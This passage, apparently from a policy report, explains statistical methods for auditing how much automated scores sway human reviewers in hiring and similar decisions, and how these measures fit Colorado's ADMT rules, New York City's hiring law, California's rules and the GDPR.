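An influence of 18 points is the share of people the score hurt minus the share it helped. A low score might help a few people, for instance if a reviewer thinks the software has been unfair to someone and gives them the benefit of the doubt. The score could therefore have changed more than 18 per cent of the decisions.

Let *a* be the share of applicants whom reviewers reject only if the score is visible, and *b* the share whom they reject only if it is hidden. The trial shows that *a* − *b* = 18. The score changed the decision for both groups, so the share of decisions changed is *a* + *b*, which equals 18 + 2*b*. Since *b* can't be less than zero, the score changed at least 18 per cent of decisions. Everyone in the second group advances when the score is visible, and reviewers advanced only 18 per cent of the applicants whose scores they saw, so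 *b* can't be more than 18. The score therefore changed at most 18 + (2 × 18) = 54 per cent of decisions.

| Share of applicants | Fewest changes | In between | Most changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected either way | 64% | 55% | 46% |
| Rejected only if the score is visible | 18% | 27% | 36% |
| Rejected only if the score is hidden | 0% | 9% | 18% |
| Advanced either way | 18% | 9% | 0% |
| Decisions changed | 18% | 36% | 54% |

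All three columns produce rejection rates of 82 and 64 per cent, so auditors can't tell them apart from the trial's results. Adding applicants would make the estimates of those two rates more precise but wouldn't narrow the range between 18 and 54, because each applicant gets only one decision, with the score or without it, and nobody sees what the other would have been. Giving the same reviewer the same file twice doesn't solve the problem, because the reviewer is likely to remember it.

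An auditor who assumes that a low score never helps anyone can set *b* to zero and report 18 per cent. That assumption may be reasonable for a tool that reviewers trust. Without it, splitting the applicants into groups can narrow the range. Suppose half of them lack a required licence and reviewers reject all of these with or without the score, so the score changes no decisions in that half. In the other half, the rejection rates must have been 64 per cent with the score and 28 per cent without it. By the same reasoning as before, the score changed between 36 and 92 per cent of decisions in that half, or 18 to 46 per cent of decisions across all applicants.

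The range matters to anyone who brings an individual claim. Of the 820 people whom reviewers rejected after seeing a score, between 180 and 360 would otherwise have advanced, so the chance that the score made the difference for any one of them is between 22 and 44 per cent. An American civil court usually requires a claimant to show that this is more likely than not. None of the 820 could meet that standard with the trial's results alone, even though at least 180 of them would have advanced without the score. Austria's highest administrative court requires proof that a score decisively shaped the decision about a particular consumer, which a trial of this kind can't supply.

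### The cost of showing that an effect is trivial

A trial needs few cases to detect strong influence but far more to detect weak influence. The table gives the number of cases needed for an 80 per cent chance of a statistically significant result, assuming that reviewers who don't see the score reject 64 per cent of applicants.

| True influence | Cases needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 18 points | About 90 |
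| 10 points | About 330 |
| 5 points | About 1,400 |
| 2 points | About 8,900 |
| 1 point | About 36,000 |

Halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of cases needed to detect it. If reviewers reject about half the applicants instead of 64 per cent, detecting a difference of 2 percentage points takes about 9,800 cases in each group.

An employer that wants to prove that its tool has only a trivial effect must show that the whole confidence interval for that effect lies within some small margin, because failing to find an effect doesn't show that there is none. If the score has no influence and the margin is 2 points either way, this takes about 9,900 cases in each group, or nearly 20,000 low-scored applicants. Few employers have that many. With 1,000 in each group, the employer in the example could rule out only effects of more than about 4 points.

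An employer would be tempted to run a small trial. If the AI's recommendations truly shifted decisions by 5 percentage points, a trial with 100 applicants in each group would find a significant difference only about 12 per cent of the time. Otherwise, the employer could accurately report that it had found no significant difference. A regulator should ask for the upper end of the confidence interval, which in a trial of that size would typically be above 15 percentage points.

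A vendor could collect enough cases by pooling them across its customers. But the result would be an average, and the same tool can influence people much more in one office than in another.

### Jumps at a cut-off

Some companies already hold data that can show a tool's influence on reviewers without an experiment. Many tools turn a score into a band, such as red below 50 and amber from 50 upwards. Applicants who score 49 and 50 are nearly alike, so if reviewers treat them very differently, the colour is the likely reason.

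Suppose reviewers reject 74 per cent of applicants who score 49 and 61 per cent of those who score 50, while elsewhere the rejection rate falls by about one percentage point for each extra point of score. The change of colour between 49 and 50 then accounts for about 12 of the 13 percentage points. Albright made the same kind of comparison between defendants on either side of a cutoff in Kentucky, and had to subtract a gap that existed before the recommendation was introduced.

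The auditor needs the scores, the cut-off, the decisions and at least a few hundred cases close to the cut-off. These records can come from before anyone expected an audit. The auditor also needs to check that nothing else changes at 50. If the company telephones everyone in the amber band, the call may explain the jump. Staff who enter the data might also push a favoured applicant over the cut-off.

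The method measures only the label's effect on people near the line. Reviewers who see a plain score may become gradually stricter as scores fall, but the data would look the same if they never saw the score and judged weaker applicants on their merits. A company that replaces its colour bands with plain scores may therefore remove the evidence of influence on reviewers while some of that influence remains.

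### Judgements before and after the output

If reviewers write down a judgement, see the output and then decide, an auditor can see how far each of them moved. For numerical judgements the usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose a nurse would have approved eight hours of home care, but sees the software suggest two and approves five. The nurse's weight of advice is (5 − 8) / (2 − 8) = 0.5. A nurse who ignores the software scores 0, and one who adopts its figure scores 1.

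The formula is undefined when the first judgement equals the advice, and it becomes erratic when the two are close. If the nurse had started at 8, seen 7.5 and settled on 7, the weight would be 2, even though the judgement moved by only one hour. Averages can also mislead, because ten nurses who each move halfway to the advice have the same average weight as five who copy the software and five who ignore it, but the two groups need different remedies.

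For yes-or-no decisions, the auditor can count how often reviewers switch when the AI's output contradicts their first view. If the output contradicts them in 200 cases and they switch in 50, the switching rate is 25 per cent. Some reviewers would have changed their minds on a second look anyway, so a careful auditor also asks a comparison group to reconsider without seeing any output.

The main weakness of this measure is that recording a first view changes the process. People who have written down a view may resist advice that would otherwise have swayed them. The measure is therefore sound for a company that always records first views, but it probably understates the score's influence at a company that does so only for a month of testing and then goes back to showing the score first.

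### Planted errors

An auditor can also insert outputs known to be wrong and count how many the reviewers fail to catch. In hiring, a panel that hasn't seen any scores could pick 120 old applications that clearly deserve an interview. The auditor would remove the names, attach a low score to 60 of them and no score to the rest, and slip them all into the reviewers' ordinary work.

Suppose reviewers reject 33 of the 60 cases with false scores (55 per cent) and 12 of the 60 without scores (20 per cent). The false scores then account for 35 percentage points of the failure rate, not all 55. The 95 per cent confidence interval is about 19 to 51 points, so an effect this large is detectable even in a small sample.

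Planting errors in old applications is better than planting them in live ones, because an error in a live file could keep a real person from getting a job. These tests still take staff time, and reviewers who recognise one may tell their colleagues. The results also depend on which errors are planted. Reviewers may catch a low score on an outstanding CV and still follow the software whenever two applicants are close, which is where most of its influence may lie. In Allegheny County, some wrong scores reached staff by accident, so nobody had to choose the errors, but few auditors will have accidental errors to study.

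### What the logs record

Log measures will be the cheapest for most companies. The most informative one is often the share of files that nobody opened. A reviewer who didn't open a file can't have relied on anything in it, so every rejection of an unopened file rests on the AI's output or on whatever else the list displayed. Opening a file doesn't show that the reviewer relied on it, because they can still decide by the score.

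Auditors can use time per file to identify reviews that were too short, such as four seconds spent on a CV. Long times are less reliable because a reviewer may leave a file open while at lunch. An auditor can partly correct for this by using the median and counting only the time in which the reviewer scrolled or typed.

Override rates are more useful when the auditor breaks them down by type of case. Suppose reviewers override 10 per cent of recommendations overall, and the software is known to misread CVs with long career breaks. If they override 30 per cent of the recommendations on those CVs and 8 per cent of the others, they are probably noticing the fault. If they override 10 per cent of both, they may be overriding at random, or to meet a target.

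These figures are best for finding where a trial or a set of planted errors would be worth the money. None of them measures influence directly.

### Changes after a model update

When a vendor updates its software, some applicants get a different output than they would have before. Suppose an auditor can run both versions on every file and identifies the applicants whom the old version marks red and the new one amber. Reviewers rejected 75 per cent of such applicants before the update, when they saw red, and 60 per cent afterwards, when they saw amber. Among applicants whom both versions mark the same, the rejection rate fell from 70 to 68 per cent over the same period, perhaps because the company had more vacancies. Subtracting that 2-point fall from the 15-point fall leaves about 13 points for the change of colour.

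The auditor needs the date of the update and a working copy of the old version, which few deployers will have kept. The Colorado General Assembly has made the dates easier to find by requiring developers of covered tools to keep version identifiers, changelogs and notices of material updates for at least three years. Developers must also notify deployers of any update likely to materially affect the outputs. The Act lists the same kinds of record for deployers, but only as items their records "may include".

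The method fails if something else changes at the same time. Vendors often announce an update with a training session, and reviewers who have just heard that the software is more accurate may follow its recommendations more closely.

### What research on reliance adds

An agreement rate combines two abilities that researchers who study human–AI teams try to separate: accepting advice that is better than one's own first answer, and refusing advice that is worse. Measuring either ability requires a known correct answer, and Chen and colleagues designed their hiring task to have one.

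An employer usually can't check whether a hiring decision was correct, since nobody learns how a rejected applicant would have done the job. A lender is only slightly better off, because it sees whether borrowers repay but not whether the people it refused would have. Auditors can measure a tool's influence more easily, because they need only the reviewers' decisions. But an influence of 18 points might come from reviewers deferring to a bad tool or learning from a good one, and auditors can't tell which from the trial.

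Asking reviewers whether the software affected them is the easiest measure, but it was unreliable in the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, where some participants who called the recommendations unimportant had largely followed them. As in the Dane County trial, reviewers may also apply what they learn from visible scores to files without scores. Randomising reviewers instead of files prevents this, but the same number of files then provides much less information. If decisions by the same reviewer are modestly correlated (0.05), 20 reviewers with 100 files each provide about as much information as 340 independent files.

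Written summaries are harder to study than scores because they often contain no recommendation, so there is no agreement rate to calculate. Their average influence might also be zero if they help as many applicants as they hurt. An auditor could instead measure how often recruiters disagree with each other. Suppose two recruiters who read the same full CV disagree about 20 per cent of applicants, while a recruiter with the CV and one with only the summary disagree about 28 per cent. The extra 8 points suggest that the summary is changing decisions in one direction or the other. This comparison would be a practical way to test the summary that left out the warehouse applicant's night shift.

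### Matching the measures to the laws

A precise estimate of influence would settle some legal disputes and be nearly irrelevant in others.

| Law | What it asks | Most useful measures | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's hiring law | Whether the output is the only criterion, outweighs each of the others or overrules a person | The scoring formula; files never opened; judgements before and after | How to rank the criteria when nobody has assigned weights |
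| California's privacy rules | Whether the reviewer understands the output, analyses other information and can change the decision | Files opened, time per file, planted errors | Whether the output influences a qualified reviewer, which doesn't matter under these rules |
| Colorado's 2026 Act | Whether the output is more than a de minimis factor and affects the outcome | A trial with hidden scores; jumps at a cut-off; a record of when the reviewer saw the score | How large an effect is more than de minimis |
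| Article 22 of the GDPR | Whether the decision draws strongly on the score | A trial; jumps at a cut-off; model updates | What happened to one particular person |
| The AI Act's exemption | Whether the system materially influences the outcome | A trial with several customers before the general release | How later customers will use the system |

Hiding the score in a trial shows how much it affects decisions, but New York's legal test is whether the score matters more than other criteria, such as the interview. The auditor would therefore have to hide each criterion in turn and compare the effects.

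Auditors can use log data to check what a business tells people about the tools that California's rules cover. Zweifel-Keegan notes that the business's notice must state whether the tool's output is the only factor in the decision or one of several, and what part a human plays. A notice that says a human makes the decision would be hard to defend if reviewers never opened most of the files.

Colorado has gone furthest towards putting measurable evidence into its rules. The Act allows the attorney general to clarify "materially influence" through "presumptions, illustrative examples, and objective indicators", and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked for clear and objective indicators in its September *Comment on Colorado ADMT*. According to Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter for recruiters, the attorney general adopted rules on 19 November. Staney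 adds that the rules are not yet final and that a court order in xAI's lawsuit has put enforcement on hold until two weeks after the judge's ruling.

Going by the passages Staney quotes, the legal presumption now applies once the deployer reviews a score or recommendation before or during the decision. Agreement with the outcome no longer seems necessary. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) had asked for that change, but the Department appears not to have adopted the Chamber's proposed replacement, so the presumption is broader than the one the Chamber opposed.

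The adopted rules list evidence that can rebut the presumption: that the reviewer independently analysed substantial other information, had the time "reasonably necessary" to do so, and had the authority and expertise to decide. A decision inconsistent with the output is also evidence. In the rules' example, a hiring manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at the AI scores. The presumption applies, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of the review. A manager who simply hires the top-ranked candidate can't rebut it.

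Logs can supply much of this evidence, especially on time and on decisions that went against the output. But none of the items Staney lists covers what the manager would have decided without the score.

The attorney general could add indicators that better measure whether the tool influences decisions. One is whether the screen shows the output before the reviewer records a view, which an inspector can check in the software's settings. Another is the share of rejected applicants whose files nobody opened. A third, for large enough employers, is a trial in which the top of the confidence interval for the tool's effect falls below a stated margin. With a margin of 5 percentage points and a tool that has no influence, about 1,600 cases in each group would be enough. A small employer would have to rely on the first two indicators, or post the notice and send the letters.

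The rule should not accept a finding of "no significant difference", because the smallest trials would pass most easily. A fixed margin would let businesses know in advance what they have to prove, which "de minimis" does not, though they could fairly object that any margin is arbitrary.

Vendors are well placed to build such trials into their products. In August, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) proposed that developers' instructions include ways to monitor a tool, "as appropriate" by collecting and analysing aggregate data. A setting that hides a random tenth of the scores would fit that description, and a deployer could leave it on all year.

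### Missing records

A Colorado firm that decides it is outside the Act may keep no logs, so auditors may find the least evidence at the companies they most want to examine. The presumption partly makes up for this, because a firm with no records will struggle to rebut it. The attorney general must still find the firm and show that the reviewer saw the output. If the software's default screen displays the score beside each applicant's name, that may be enough to establish that the reviewer saw it.

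Even where logs exist, they may not contain what an auditor needs. Staney writes of recruiting, "We tracked how fast. We never tracked how." A system built to report how many applications each recruiter clears in a day may not record which documents the recruiter opened or whether the score was on the screen.

Applicants could supply some of the missing data. The Colorado Department of Law proposed in August that a rejection letter disclose the person's score if it was a principal reason for the decision. Its October draft would also have treated a final score or ranking as personal data that a person can request. Crenshaw objected that people could use disclosed scores to reverse-engineer proprietary models and commit fraud, and wanted companies to disclose only the categories of underlying data.

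If scores become available, a union or consumer group could collect them from rejected applicants and look for a cut-off. It wouldn't need to know who was accepted. When the rejection rate drops from 74 to 61 per cent at a score of 50, the number of rejected people at 50 should be about a sixth lower than at 49, since applicants' scores are usually spread fairly smoothly. People who join such a project are not a random sample, but those who scored 49 have no obvious reason to be much keener to join than those who scored 50. This method can't find companies that wrongly treat themselves as outside the Act, because those companies send no letters.

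### Reviewers who know about the test

People who know an auditor is watching tend to work more carefully. In a trial, they may read every CV to the end, and the recommendation's influence might fall from its usual 18 points to 8 while the auditor is there. Records from before the audit avoid this problem, which is one advantage of studying cut-offs and model updates. A year-long trial also helps, because few people keep up the extra care for that long.

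If managers also use these logs to discipline slow reviewers, they will hurry, and if managers discipline reviewers who follow the software too often, they will override it just to appear independent. An auditor can reduce both risks by reporting results for teams instead of individuals. But team results hide a reviewer who approves everything, so someone independent of the line managers may still need to see the individual figures.

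### Fairness to the applicants in a trial

If the employer already uses the tool on everyone, randomly showing reviewers only some of the low scores makes nobody worse off than usual. In the worked example, reviewers would reject about 1,640 people if they saw all 2,000 scores, but they reject 1,460 in the trial. The trial still seems unfair to the people whose scores are shown, because the random draw makes their rejection rate 18 percentage points higher than that of people whose scores are hidden.

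The objection is stronger if the score helps people. Hiding a high score from reviewers may mean a good applicant misses an interview. In the Colorado child protection trial, children whose scores the team could see had fewer injury admissions afterwards, so withholding a useful score might have done harm. An employer can reduce this risk by recording the first decision, then having every application rejected in the trial read again without the score. When a mistake could injure somebody, as in medical care, using old files and planted errors is better than hiding information about live cases.

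### Measures that companies can game

When a figure decides whether a law applies, companies have a reason to manipulate it. The override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers reverse, is the easiest to manipulate. A company could tell each reviewer to reverse one recommendation in twenty, then reject most of those applicants at the next stage without an interview. Colorado's adopted rules make this more attractive if they let a company cite overrides in other cases as evidence about the disputed case. An auditor can track the applicants whose recommendations were reversed through to the final decision, and check whether reviewers override more often when the software is wrong.

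Records of review time and file openings are easy to inflate, because a reviewer or a program can open every file without reading it. Auditors could also plant errors in files and measure how often reviewers catch them, which is harder to fake because a reviewer has to read the file to spot the error.

A trial can make the software's influence look small if it tests a vacancy where most applicants would be rejected anyway. Suppose 500 people apply for a job and the recruiter interviews ten, so that 98 per cent would be rejected even without the software. A low score can then raise an applicant's chance of rejection by at most 2 percentage points. Even a one-point increase would halve the applicant's chance of an interview, from 2 per cent to 1. The auditor should therefore report the change in the chance of success alongside the change in the rejection rate. The auditor, not the employer,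 should also choose which vacancies and months to test.
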